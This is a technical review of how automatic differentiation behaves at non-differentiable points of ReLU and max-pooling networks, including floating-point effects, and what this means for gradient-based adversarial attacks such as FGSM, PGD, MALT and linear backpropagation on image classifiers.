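The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$, so its derivative is 1 everywhere. At $x=0$ both ReLUs receive zero, and if $s$ is the value used for ReLU's derivative there, the backward pass computes $s\cdot 1-s\cdot(-1)=2s$. Lee, Park and Aiken (2023) use this example in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters* to show that PyTorch and TensorFlow, which set $s=0$, return 0 instead of 1. Setting $s=1$ would give 2. For a program that outputs $x$ directly,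 automatic differentiation returns the correct value, so it can return different derivatives at the same point for two programs that compute the same function.

Each ReLU contributes the interval from 0 to 1 at its corner, and combining the two gives the interval from 0 to 2. The Clarke subdifferential of the whole function contains only 1. The chain rule guarantees that the combined interval contains the Clarke subdifferential, but not that they are equal, so automatic differentiation may return a value outside the subdifferential.

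On either side of zero, exactly one of the two units is on. At zero, with $s=0$, the backward pass treats both as off, so it returns the gradient for an activation pattern that no nearby input has.

The result can also be wrong at a real kink. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ has slope $\tfrac12$ to the left of zero and 1 to the right, yet the same software returns a derivative of 0 there. An attack that relied on this value would not move the input, although the function is increasing at that point. For instance, if a network passed each raw pixel through such a pair of units, the gradient through that pair would be zero for every fully black pixel, whose value is exactly zero.

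The same effect lets an evaluator change $\mathrm{ReLU}'(0)$ without editing the library. Bertoin and colleagues point out that the expression

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+s\,\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+x\big)$$

always equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, because the bracket is always zero. Standard software nevertheless returns the slope $s$ for it at $x=0$. Rerunning an attack with this replacement is a cheap way to find out whether the result depends on the choice.

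### The measure-zero argument

Most practitioners do not worry about the points where ReLU has no derivative, on the grounds that a ReLU network is differentiable almost everywhere. "Almost everywhere" means everywhere outside a set of measure zero. A set has measure zero if a point drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of landing in it, as with a line in the plane.

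1. The inputs at which a ReLU network has no derivative form a set of measure zero.
2. A program that evaluates the network therefore almost never passes exactly zero to a ReLU.
3. When no ReLU receives zero, the ordinary chain rule holds and automatic differentiation returns the true gradient.
4. The inputs that people use behave like randomly drawn points.

The first and third steps are true. The kinks lie on the boundaries between linear regions, which have lower dimension than the regions themselves. The second step does not follow from the first, as a small example shows in Lee, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions*. Let

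$$f(x)=\tfrac12,\qquad g(y)=\mathrm{ReLU}(y-\tfrac12)+\tfrac12 .$$

The composition $g(f(x))$ equals $\tfrac12$ for every $x$, so its derivative is 0 everywhere. But the ReLU inside $g$ always receives an input of exactly zero, where ReLU has no derivative.

This refutes the argument but not its conclusion. Automatic differentiation computes $s$ times the derivative of $f$, which is $s\times0=0$, the correct answer for any finite $s$. The same thing happens in real networks when every unit in one layer is off and a unit in the next layer has no bias. That unit's input is exactly zero throughout a region of inputs, and the backward pass then multiplies the software's value for the ReLU derivative at zero by other zeros, so that value has no effect on the result.

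Lee and colleagues show that filling in values at kinks cannot always make the chain rule hold almost everywhere if the functions need only be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. In one example, the inner function climbs from 0 to 1, with slope 2 on half of the interval and slope 0 on the other half, a set so finely scattered that it contains no interval. The outer function is the Cantor function, which also climbs from 0 to 1 but has slope 0 almost everywhere. Their composition has slope 2 at almost every point of the scattered set. The chain rule gives 0 there, because it multiplies the inner slope of 0 by whatever value the software uses for the outer slope. In another example, the composition of two such functions has no derivative on half of the interval.

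No neural network contains a Cantor function, so these last two cases don't matter in practice. But they show that differentiability almost everywhere is not enough to justify automatic differentiation, so any proof has to use a more specific property of ReLU networks.

The fourth step is a separate weakness that matters more for attacks, because an optimiser's points are not random. In the example run, PGD lands on a kink at every odd-numbered step. A loss made of sloping pieces often has its maxima where the pieces meet, so an accurate attack tends to end up close to kinks.

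### Piecewise-analytic functions and intensional derivatives

An analytic function has derivatives of every order and equals its Taylor series near each point, as polynomials and exponentials do. Lee and colleagues call a function PAP, for "piecewise analytic under analytic partition", if its domain divides into at most countably many pieces, each defined by analytic inequalities, and the function follows one analytic formula on each piece. ReLU is PAP because it equals 0 for $x\le0$ and $x$ for $x>0$. Lee and colleagues know of no basic operation in practical use that is not PAP.

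An intensional derivative of a piecewise function is the derivative of the formula for the piece that contains the input. It is called "intensional" because it depends on how the function is written as well as on its values. For example, ReLU can be written with three pieces, using the formula $cx$, for any real number $c$, at the single point $x=0$. The value there is still 0, but the intensional derivative is $c$, so any choice of $\mathrm{ReLU}'(0)$ is legitimate in this sense.

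Intensional derivatives have three properties that the argument above lacked.

- They exist at every input.
- They equal the ordinary derivative at almost every input.
- They satisfy the chain rule exactly, because composing two functions also composes their pieces.

If every basic operation in the software comes with an intensional derivative, then by induction over the program, the derivative computed for the whole program is also intensional, and therefore correct at almost every real-valued input. This guarantee can fail if an operation breaks the condition. For example, TensorFlow and PyTorch return infinity for the derivative of the square root at zero. The function $\sqrt{0\cdot x}$ is constantly zero, but its computed derivative at every $x$ is zero times infinity, which is "not a number" in floating-point arithmetic.

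The guarantee does not ensure a correct derivative at any particular point. The expression $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$, but the software's formula at $x=0$ is the constant 0, which agrees with $x$ there. The derivative it returns, 0, is therefore wrong but still a valid intensional derivative. Lee and colleagues also describe gradient descent on $x^2$ starting at $x=1$, with a program that treats that point as a separate piece with the constant value 1. The computed derivative there is 0, so gradient descent never moves, even though automatic differentiation is correct in their sense.

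### Conservative fields

Jérôme Bolte and Edouard Pauwels took a different route and asked what a gradient has to do for an optimiser. Their answer, which Traoré restates, concerns movement along paths. Let $D$ assign a non-empty set of vectors to each point, subject to some technical conditions on how the sets vary. $D$ is a conservative field for $f$ if, along every path $v(t)$ of bounded speed,

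$$\frac{d}{dt}f(v(t))=\dot v(t)\cdot u\quad\text{for every }u\in D(v(t)),$$

at almost every time $t$. Whichever vector one picks from the set, it must predict the rate at which $f$ changes along the path, except during a set of moments that add up to no time.

The example network shows why kinks pass this test. A path that crosses the line $x_2=-0.5$ is on the kink for only an instant, which does not count. A path that runs along the line has velocity $(c,0)$, and its product with $(2,1-6s)$ is $2c$ for every $s$, because the possible gradients differ only in the direction perpendicular to the line. Even the wrong derivative of the identity function passes, since a path is at $x=0$ only at isolated instants or while it is standing still.

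Bolte and Pauwels proved, according to Traoré, that automatic differentiation returns a member of a conservative field for a broad class of functions that includes ReLU networks. The gradients it computes along a path therefore add up to the true change in the loss. PGD, however, computes the gradient once and uses it for a whole step. On the way from $(-0.5,-0.5)$ to $(-1,-1)$, the computed gradient predicts a falling margin at the first instant and a rising one at every later instant. These gradients add up along the path to the correct total, a rise of 1.5, but PGD used only the first.

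Conservative fields can contain more than the Clarke subdifferential. Traoré's example is the function $|x|$, computed with the formula $2x$ at the single point zero. The formula gives the right value there, but its derivative is 2, while the Clarke subdifferential runs only from $-1$ to $1$. His main theorem covers continuous functions made of finitely many smooth pieces of almost any shape. It proves that the derivative of the formula used at each point always belongs to a conservative field. The theorem covers some functions that earlier proofs did not, but he acknowledges that those proofs already covered ReLU networks, so for them it offers a second proof but no stronger guarantee.

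Traoré also proves that if an optimiser follows these gradients with step sizes that shrink slowly towards zero, and its points stay within a bounded area, then with probability one it approaches points where an average of the vectors in $D$ is zero. Such a point need not be a critical point of the function. For example, $x=0$ qualifies for the program $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, even though the function is increasing there. Under a further condition that ReLU networks satisfy, the limits are critical points in Clarke's sense for almost any starting point and step-size scaling. PGD with a fixed step and a sign operation doesn't meet the conditions for either result, and even if it did, a critical point of the loss need not be an adversarial example.

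### Machine numbers and the role of biases

All these theorems hold for almost every real number, but the 32-bit floating-point numbers are a finite set with measure zero, so the theorems could fail on all of them. Lee, Park and Aiken construct a program for which this happens. It adds together one pair of ReLUs for each floating-point number, with the pair's corner at that number. The program computes $x$ plus a constant, so its derivative is 1 everywhere. Because every floating-point number is at a corner, adjusting a constant in the program can make automatic differentiation return any value at these inputs.

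For networks with a separate bias for every unit, they prove a stronger result about derivatives with respect to the weights, with the input held fixed. Automatic differentiation returns the derivative wherever one exists. Elsewhere, it returns an element of the Clarke subdifferential, provided that $\mathrm{ReLU}'(0)$ is 0 or 1. The biases make this possible because changing one shifts its unit's input independently of the other units in the layer. Every combination of zero-input units being on or off therefore occurs at some nearby setting of the weights, so the impossible pattern in the identity example cannot arise.

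They also show that the share of computer-representable weight settings at which a network lacks a derivative is at most the number of kinks in its activation functions divided by the number of machine numbers. For a million ReLUs and 32-bit weights, this bound is about 0.02%. With 16-bit weights there are only about 65,000 machine numbers, so the bound for the same network exceeds 100% and gives no information.

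The theorem does not carry over to input gradients. With biases, the identity example becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+b_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x+b_2)$. When both biases are zero and $x=0$, the computed derivatives with respect to the weights and biases are acceptable in Clarke's sense, as the theorem guarantees, but the computed derivative with respect to $x$ is 0 when it should be 1. An attacker can change only the input, which shifts all the units together rather than one at a time. The theorem usually does not cover convolutional layers even for weights, because these layers share each bias among many outputs.

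### How often the choice matters in finite precision

The proof also assumes that automatic differentiation makes no rounding errors. To test the effect of these errors, Bertoin and colleagues trained two copies of a digit classifier from the same starting weights on the same batches of images, one with $\mathrm{ReLU}'(0)=0$ and the other with $\mathrm{ReLU}'(0)=1$. The copies were identical until the 65th update, when some unit in the first layer received an input of exactly zero and they diverged. In exact arithmetic, such an input would occur with probability zero. The two runs did not diverge in 64-bit precision.

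Rounding can make a ReLU's input exactly zero because it places every result on a grid that includes zero. Sums of numbers around 1 are rounded to multiples of roughly $10^{-3}$ in 16 bits, $10^{-7}$ in 32 bits and $10^{-16}$ in 64 bits. In 32 bits, a single unit's input is rarely exactly zero, but a network with about a thousand hidden units has sixty million chances to produce a zero over 60,000 training images.

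To estimate how often the choice between 0 and 1 for ReLU's derivative at zero affects the gradient, Bertoin and colleagues drew 1,000 random weight settings for a fully connected network and ran all of MNIST through each. They counted a setting as affected if the choice changed the gradient of any batch.

| Precision | Weight settings affected |
|---|---|
| 16 bits | 100% |
| 32 bits | 40% |
| 64 bits | 0% |

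The 40% is the chance of at least one hit in a pass over the whole dataset. For a single batch, the paper gives a chance of 0.05% at 16 bits and 0.0002% at 32 bits. The 32-bit figure is inconsistent with the 40%, which implies at least 0.0006% per batch even if every batch held a single image. In affected batches at 32 bits, the difference between the two gradients typically had 25 times the norm of the gradient computed with $\mathrm{ReLU}'(0)=0$. Wider and deeper networks were affected more often.

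These are gradients with respect to the weights of a randomly initialised network, whereas an attack uses gradients with respect to the input, usually of a trained network. The choice of $\mathrm{ReLU}'(0)$ can change the input gradient only if some unit receives exactly zero while the backward pass delivers a non-zero value to it. If that unit has its own bias, the derivative for the bias is that value times $\mathrm{ReLU}'(0)$, so the weight gradient changes as well. In networks whose ReLU units have their own biases, weight gradients therefore depend on the choice at least as often as input gradients do, for the same image and weights.

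The value chosen for ReLU's derivative at zero can change a parameter gradient without changing the input gradient. Suppose every unit in one layer is off, and a unit in the next layer has a bias of exactly zero. The derivative for that bias depends on the chosen value, but the input gradient does not, because the backward pass multiplies by zero at the units that are off. The 40% is therefore an upper bound for input gradients in that experiment. It does not directly predict how often the chosen value affects PGD, because PGD computes gradients at many perturbed versions of each image.

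### Ties in max-pooling

Max-pooling layers, like ReLU, create kinks in an image classifier. A max-pooling layer passes on the largest value in each small patch, and it has no derivative when two values tie for largest. Standard software sends the whole gradient to the first of the tied values, but it can instead be divided equally among them. Boustany (2024), in *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff*, compared these two rules on VGG11, a convolutional network, using 1,000 random weight settings and the CIFAR-10 images.

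| Precision | Weight settings affected | Batches affected |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 100% | 100% |
| 32 bits | 100% | 46.67% |
| 64 bits | 0% | 0% |

These rates are far higher than those for ReLU, even though Boustany counted a difference only if it exceeded a threshold. At 32 and 64 bits, the threshold was the largest variation between repeated runs of the same program on a graphics processor. Smaller differences almost always occurred. For a smaller network at 32 bits, the two rules never gave identical results, though in 98.78% of cases the difference was around $10^{-7}$ or less. Boustany attributes these small differences to rounding. For example, with the four values $(1.4,1.4,1.4,1.4)$, adding four quarters of 1.4 gives a slightly different result from taking 1.4 once.

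Ties are common in images because neighbouring pixels often have the same value, as in the black background of a handwritten digit. The rule for ties can affect whether an attack succeeds. Suppose a max-pooling layer acts directly on four equal pixels and the attacker wants to lower its output. Under the standard rule, only the first pixel has a non-zero gradient, so a PGD step lowers only that pixel and the maximum does not change. Under the equal-shares rule, one step lowers all four pixels, and the maximum falls. The two rules work equally well for raising the output, because raising one pixel is enough.

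Even the tiny rounding differences can have visible effects under an $L_\infty$ budget, because PGD keeps only the sign of each entry. An entry of $10^{-8}$ that should have been zero moves its pixel by a full step. The effect on the loss is small to begin with, since the true slope in that direction is zero. (Rounding can also make the loss itself equal to zero, which is a separate problem.)

The evidence now suggests that the derivative chosen at non-differentiable points has a modest effect on training. Bertoin and colleagues first reported that the choice of $\mathrm{ReLU}'(0)$ clearly influenced test accuracy, but according to Boustany, they reported in a 2023 erratum that the influence was much weaker. Boustany also found that the pooling rule made little difference to accuracy unless he used unrealistically large derivative values.

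### Networks whose computed gradients are arbitrary

The studies so far concern mismatches that rounding causes by accident. In *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions*, Park, Park and Hwang (2026) ask how bad the mismatch in input gradients could be if someone designed it. They prove that for almost any table of output values and almost any table of input gradients, some floating-point network produces both, even if the two tables are unrelated. Seven layers are enough in the common 32-bit format. The result holds for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid as well as for ReLU, so kinks are not the cause.

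The construction adds the outputs of two networks. The first computes the desired values, but its weights shrink the backward signal until it rounds to zero, while its biases keep the forward signal intact. The second outputs zero for every input and has the desired gradient. The sum therefore has the first network's values and the second network's gradients. The second network would be impossible in exact arithmetic, since a function that is zero everywhere has a zero gradient everywhere.

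Park and colleagues mention that this could protect a network from gradient-based attacks, if the network classified correctly while automatic differentiation returned a zero gradient for every input. This would be an extreme form of gradient masking, because PGD would never leave its starting point. But the construction needs a separate block of units for every input in the domain. For images of realistic size, that would be an astronomically large number of blocks. The result proves that such networks exist but does not show that training produces anything like them.

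Ordinary rounding can cause a milder version of this effect. A network can apply two weight matrices $A$ and $B$ one after the other, or apply their precomputed product $AB$. In exact arithmetic, both programs compute the same function with the same gradient. In floating point, as Park and colleagues point out, they round in different places, and their gradients can differ even when their outputs agree.

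## Why a gradient goes out of date between linear regions

A gradient step crosses a kink far more often than it lands on one. When it crosses one, the gradient at the starting point is correct, but the step leaves the linear region where that gradient applies. Neither higher precision nor a different value for $\mathrm{ReLU}'(0)$ prevents this.

### A true gradient and a step that is too long

The gradient of the margin is exact inside its own linear region and can change wherever a unit switches on or off. For a network with one hidden layer, $f(x)=\sum_j a_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot x+b_j)$, the gradient changes by the contributions of the units that switched:

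$$\nabla f(x+\delta)-\nabla f(x)=\sum_{j\text{ turned on}}a_jw_j-\sum_{j\text{ turned off}}a_jw_j .$$

In the example network, $v$ turns on when the input crosses the line $x_2=-0.5$ from above. This adds $3\times(0,-2)$ to the gradient of the margin, changing it from $(2,1)$ to $(2,-5)$.

FGSM from the origin with an $L_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$ moves to $(-\varepsilon,-\varepsilon)$. The margin there is $1.5-3\varepsilon$ up to a budget of 0.5 and $3\varepsilon-1.5$ after that, so

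$$m(-\varepsilon,-\varepsilon)=|1.5-3\varepsilon|\quad\text{for }0\le\varepsilon\le\tfrac43 .$$

Beyond $\tfrac43$ the margin keeps rising, so FGSM never succeeds on this input. Its best result is a tie at a budget of 0.5, even though the point $(-\varepsilon,-0.5)$ is adversarial for every budget above 0.5. Raising the budget from 0.5 to 1 makes the attack worse, returning the margin to its starting value of 1.5.

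FGSM would fail at that budget even with a better gradient. When no entry of the gradient is zero, FGSM always ends at a corner of the square. The margins at the four corners are 0.5, 1.5, 4.5 and 5.5, so no corner is adversarial. The attack therefore needs shorter steps as well as a better direction.

PGD with a budget of 1 and a step size of 0.4 reaches a negative margin by recomputing the gradient. Its first step goes to $(-0.4,-0.4)$, where the margin is 0.3. The second crosses the kink to $(-0.8,-0.8)$, where the margin rises to 0.9. The gradient there is $(2,-5)$, so the third step lowers $x_1$ and raises $x_2$, arriving at $(-1,-0.4)$ with a margin of $-0.9$. Although the second step raised the margin, it moved PGD into the region whose gradient produced the successful third step.

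### Regions where the gradient is zero

Recomputing the gradient does not help if it is zero. At $(-3,0)$ both units of the example network are off and $m=-2.5$, so the network predicts the second class. If that is the correct label, the margin is now $-m=2.5$ and the attacker must raise $m$ above zero. The nearest adversarial examples are about 0.92 away, just below $(-3,-0.92)$. But the gradient is zero throughout this linear region, so an attack that follows it never moves from the starting point.

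Starting PGD from a random point can help. Within an $L_\infty$ budget of 1 around $(-3,0)$, a quarter of the square lies below $x_2=-0.5$, where $v$ is on. Runs that start there move down to $x_2=-1$ and succeed. About 6% of the square lies where $u$ is on, and runs from there climb to a corner where $m$ is still $-1.5$. The remaining 69% is flat, so runs that start there don't move. Since each random start has a one in four chance of success, ten would all fail about 6% of the time.

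The gradient can also be zero where no small perturbation changes the output. Montanari and Wu (2023), in *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations*, describe a random network whose units compute $\max(0,t-1)$ on inputs much smaller in norm than usual. With high probability, every unit stays far below its threshold, and a small perturbation leaves the output unchanged. An attacker cannot distinguish this case from the one at $(-3,0)$ by the zero gradient alone.

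### How many units switch in a trained network

Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) made an early measurement of switching in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*. They trained a small CIFAR-10 classifier with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, and ran FGSM against it with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. Between the original and the perturbed image, 7.73% of the ReLU units switched, and 20.60% of the max-pooling units changed which value they passed on. Larger budgets switched more units. These figures do not measure how much the gradient changed, since a switched unit may have large or negligible outgoing weights.

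To see how much the switching weakened attacks, they left the forward pass alone and changed only the backward pass, which is one use of a general method called BPDA. For the backward pass, they replaced the slope of ReLU with the slope of softplus, a smooth curve that follows ReLU closely away from zero. They also replaced max-pooling with $L_p$-norm pooling, which divides the gradient among all the values in a patch and gives more to the larger ones. Because the forward pass is still the real network, any adversarial example this attack finds is genuine.

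The plain softplus function is $\log(1+e^z)$, and its slope is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. At the origin of the example network, the input to $v$ is $-1$, so the backward pass multiplies $v$'s contribution by 0.27 instead of 0. The computed gradient of the margin becomes about $(1.96,-0.63)$ instead of $(2,1)$. This is wrong within the origin's own region, where lowering $x_2$ slightly lowers the margin, but it reflects the kink 0.5 away. PGD with steps of 0.4 now goes to $(-0.4,0.4)$ and then to $(-0.8,0)$, where the margin is $-0.1$, so it succeeds one step earlier than with the true gradient. If it continues, the margin never falls below $-0.5$, while PGD with the true gradient reaches $-0.9$.

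Lee and Chandrakasan tested eight networks, all trained without explicit regularisation, at a budget of 4/255. They applied the correction only to images on which the ordinary attack had failed. The accuracies for five of the networks follow.

| Network | FGSM | FGSM, corrected | PGD | PGD, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 19.50% | 18.41% | 2.55% | 2.54% |
| WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | 21.90% | 15.87% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
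| Small network with batch normalisation, SVHN | 28.60% | 24.35% | 2.80% | 2.60% |
| WideResNet-28, SVHN | 49.74% | 39.69% | 4.06% | 3.79% |
| WideResNet-50, TinyImageNet | 19.78% | 18.24% | 2.02% | 1.58% |

SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. The correction lowered FGSM accuracy by as much as 10 points but changed PGD accuracy by less than half a point on all eight networks. Lee and Chandrakasan attribute the difference to PGD's shorter steps, which switch fewer units. That fits the example network, where FGSM fails at every budget and PGD needs three steps.

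Two features of the experiment limit the comparison. PGD had already reduced accuracy on most of these networks to below 5%, so a correction could lower it only a little further. FGSM has no randomness, so only its corrected version got a second attempt, whereas ordinary PGD got extra random starts to match the corrected version's extra attempts. Networks with some real robustness are more informative. On two MNIST networks trained for provable robustness, all of the paper's corrections together lowered accuracy under PGD by 0.87 and 1.61 points, and Lee and Chandrakasan identify the non-differentiable operations as the main source of the reduction. An exact solver put the first network's true robust accuracy at 52.40%. Its accuracy was 54.96% under ordinary PGD and 54.09% under the corrected attack, so the corrections closed about a third of the gap.

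Their separate correction for losses close to zero usually had a larger effect than the softplus correction. It cut one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under PGD from 6.26% to 0.10%. For FGSM on the SVHN WideResNet, however, the softplus correction had the larger effect.

### Why gradients work at all

FGSM can fool a network even when nearly 8% of the units switch during one step, partly because the contributions of the switched units tend to cancel. The clearest results on this cancellation are for untrained networks with random weights.

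Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study the function

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}a_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot x),$$

with $k$ units and $d$ inputs. Each $a_j$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random, each $w_j$ is a random vector of length about 1, and the input has length $\sqrt d$. The sign of $f$ gives the predicted class. With high probability the output is no larger than a constant and the gradient is no shorter than a constant, whatever the values of $d$ and $k$. If $f$ were linear, a step of constant length along the gradient would therefore change its sign. For a photograph with 150,528 input values, $\sqrt d$ is 388, so the step would be tiny compared with the image.

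The remaining question is whether the gradient stays roughly the same over that step. Bubeck and colleagues show that for a fixed perturbation of length at most $R$, the probability that a given unit switches is at most

$$R\sqrt{\frac{2\log d}{d}}+\frac1d .$$

For the photograph and a step of length 1, about 1.3% of the units switch. The switched units have unrelated weight vectors with random signs, so the sum of $n$ of them has length about $\sqrt n$, not $n$. About half of the $k$ units make up the original gradient, so the relative change is roughly $\sqrt{2n/k}$, or 16% here. An attacker's step depends on the weights, so the proof has to bound the change for all perturbations of a given length at once, which gives a weaker bound. This still shows that a single gradient step flips the sign with high probability, provided that $k$ is larger than some power of $\log d$ and smaller than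 about $e^{d^{0.24}}$. In the paper's experiments with one hidden layer, a single gradient step flipped the sign for every random network and input once $d$ and $k$ were above 50. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way at larger sizes.

The example network has two inputs and two units, so the units' contributions to the gradient don't cancel. When $v$ switches on, its contribution is larger than the entire original gradient.

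The proof treats perturbations differently according to their length:

- At the macroscopic scale, the perturbation is about as long as the input itself, and the function may be very complicated.
- At the mesoscopic scale, it is much shorter than the input but long enough to change the prediction, and the function is nearly linear.
- At the microscopic scale, it is much shorter than 1. Very few units switch, but the gradient of a ReLU network can still jump, and the proof needs a separate argument for this.

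For deeper networks, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, start from an inequality that bounds the error of the linear prediction by the change in the gradient:

$$\big|f(x+u)-f(x)-u\cdot\nabla f(x)\big|\le\|u\|\,\sup_{\|v\|\le\|u\|}\|\nabla f(x+v)-\nabla f(x)\| .$$

A gradient step can still work if the gradient jumps at every kink, as long as the total change stays small compared with the gradient's length. This has been proved for random ReLU networks of any fixed depth, if no layer is too narrow compared with the widest. The guarantee weakens as depth increases and must eventually fail, because a random ReLU network whose depth grows as a power of the input dimension computes an almost constant function and may have no adversarial examples.

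Montanari and Wu remove the upper limit on width and allow a much wider class of activation functions. They do this by proving that the network is nearly linear only along the gradient, the one direction the attack uses, whereas the earlier proofs show it in every direction around the input.

None of these theorems covers a trained network. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether a network stays nearly linear after training. Training could align the weight vectors that cancel in a random network.

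### Near-linearity in trained networks, and MALT

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much the gradient changes as an image is perturbed, using a robust ImageNet classifier and a robust CIFAR-100 classifier. They moved each test image to the edge of its $L_\infty$ budget in 100 small steps and measured the change in the gradient relative to its original length. The change was very small when the image moved in random directions. When it moved along the gradient, each step changed the gradient very little, but the changes added up to a larger total.

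The average total was nearly the same for both datasets, although an ImageNet input has 49 times as many values. Melamed and colleagues take this as a sign of near-linearity in adversarial directions too. The result is weaker than the theorems' prediction that the relative change shrinks as the dimension grows. The two classifiers also differ in architecture and budget, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dimension. Melamed and colleagues add a theorem for trained two-layer networks whose data lie in a low-dimensional subspace, but it assumes a smooth activation function and so does not cover switching ReLUs.

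Their attack, MALT (Mesoscopic Almost Linearity Targeting), uses near-linearity to decide which wrong class to aim for. In a linear classifier that predicts class $\ell$, the $L_2$ distance from the input to the boundary with class $i$ is

$$\frac{Z_\ell-Z_i}{\|\nabla Z_\ell-\nabla Z_i\|_2}.$$

The numerator is the gap between the logits, and the denominator is how fast that gap closes. A class whose logit is 5 behind but closes the gap at a rate of 5 is nearer than one that is 2 behind and closes it at a rate of 1. The targeted attacks in AutoAttack use only the numerator, so they target the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. MALT computes the ratio for the top 100 classes, using gradients at the original image, and runs Auto-PGD towards the nine with the smallest ratios.

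MALT lowered robust accuracy by 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points more than AutoAttack on five robust ImageNet models, and by 0 to 0.07 points more on four CIFAR-100 models. It also fooled the models on every image where AutoAttack did. On the 5,000 ImageNet test images, the gain is one to three images per model. In one of the new successes, the target was only the 52nd most likely class. The practical benefit is speed, since in the worst case MALT needs about 1,900 forward and backward passes per image and AutoAttack needs 9,727. MALT's ratio would not rank classes this well if the gradient at the original image were useless at the edge of the perturbation budget. This is fairly weak evidence, though, because the gradient only has to put the right class among nine candidates, and Auto-PGD then recomputes it at every step.

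### A convergence guarantee for PGD

Near-linearity explains why one gradient step often works. In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora prove a result about many steps for two-layer leaky ReLU networks with two classes. A leaky ReLU computes $\max(\alpha z,z)$, which has slope $\alpha$ instead of 0 on the negative side, so an off unit still passes back some gradient.

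They change the loss that PGD maximises. If $z$ is the margin, the usual cross-entropy loss is $\log(1+e^{-z})$, and their "reflected" loss is $-\log(1+e^{z})$. Both rise as the margin falls, but the reflected loss is concave in the margin, which suits maximisation. Suppose that somewhere within an $L_2$ budget of $\nu$ there is a strong adversarial example, at which the network gives the wrong class a probability of $p^*$. After $T$ steps of a small enough size $\eta$, PGD has found a point where the probability $p$ of the wrong class satisfies

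$$p\ge\frac12\Big(p^*-\frac{4\nu^2}{\eta T}\Big).$$

Since $p^*$ is below 1, the guaranteed value of $p$ is always below one half, so the theorem never guarantees that PGD changes the prediction. The theorem is more useful in reverse, because if a long PGD run cannot raise the probability of the wrong class to about a quarter, no strong adversarial example exists within the budget.

The theorem's definition of "strong" is demanding. With the first-layer weights scaled to a total length of 1, $N$ hidden units and output weights of size $\kappa$, it requires a point whose margin is at most $-2\nu(1-\alpha)\kappa\sqrt N$. The output of such a network can change by at most $\nu\kappa\sqrt N$ within the budget, so a correctly classified input can reach that margin only if $\alpha$ is greater than one half. Practical leaky ReLUs usually have a slope $\alpha$ of about 0.01, and ReLU has $\alpha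 = 0$. For correctly classified inputs, the guarantee therefore covers only networks that are already close to linear, and it does not explain why PGD works on ReLU networks.

### Backward passes that let off units through

Several methods try to repair the gradient by changing how the backward pass treats ReLU. The simplest is linear backpropagation, which *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2020) introduced to make adversarial examples from one network fool others. The forward pass stays the same, but the backward pass skips some ReLUs, as if their slope were always 1. An attacker can choose a layer and skip only the ReLUs after it.

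The table gives PGD results on the example network, showing what such changes can gain and lose. The budget is 1, the step size is 0.4, and the two starting points are the same as above.

| Slope used for ReLU in the backward pass | From the origin | From $(-3,0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| True slope | Succeeds at step 3 | Never moves |
| Slope of softplus | Succeeds at step 2 | Succeeds at step 3 |
| Always 1 | Stops at $(-1,1)$ with a margin of 0.5 | Succeeds at step 3 |

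If the backward pass uses a slope of 1 everywhere, it treats $v$ as on even where $v$ is far from switching on, and the computed gradient of $m$ is $(2,-5)$ at every input. PGD from the origin therefore raises $x_2$ at every step and ends at a corner, where it stays. Both altered rules move the attack out of the flat region, but neither is reliably better than the true gradient elsewhere.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical View of Linear Backpropagation and Its Convergence*, argue that linear backpropagation also makes white-box attacks converge faster. Their theorem concerns a two-layer ReLU network with random weights, where the loss is the squared difference between the network's output at the current input $x$ and its output at an "optimal" adversarial example $x^\star$. Averaged over the weights, the linear rule gives a gradient proportional to $x-x^\star$, so each step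 goes straight towards $x^\star$. The true gradient has another term, which depends on the angle between the two points. With a small enough step size, the linear rule therefore stays on average at least as close to $x^\star$ as the true gradient does after any number of steps. But the loss requires a known adversarial example, which a real attacker does not have, and an average over random weights does not rule out failures like the one in the table.

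In their experiments on CIFAR-10, the gains were large for ordinarily trained networks and short attacks. The table shows the success rates of PGD with five restarts, a budget of 8/255 and steps of 1/255.

| Network | Steps | True gradient | Linear backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 10 | 72.28% | 95.52% |
| VGG-16 | 100 | 96.54% | 99.25% |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 66.41% | 85.83% |
| ResNet-50 | 100 | 92.53% | 95.82% |
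| Robust WideResNet | 10 | 33.14% | 33.48% |
| Robust WideResNet | 100 | 38.94% | 40.44% |

Ten steps of 1/255 are too few to cross a range of 16/255, so the 10-step rows favour any method that picks a good direction early. With 100 steps, most of the advantage disappears on the ordinary networks. On the robust network, the only one of the three whose robustness is worth measuring, the gain is 1.5 points with PGD and 1.74 with Auto-PGD. These gains are small, but they matter because Auto-PGD with the true gradient missed adversarial examples that another first-order method could find. When Li and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in ResNet-50 with Swish, a smooth activation function, the 10-step gain at this budget fell from 19.4 points to 1.6. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from undoing the way ReLU blocks gradients.

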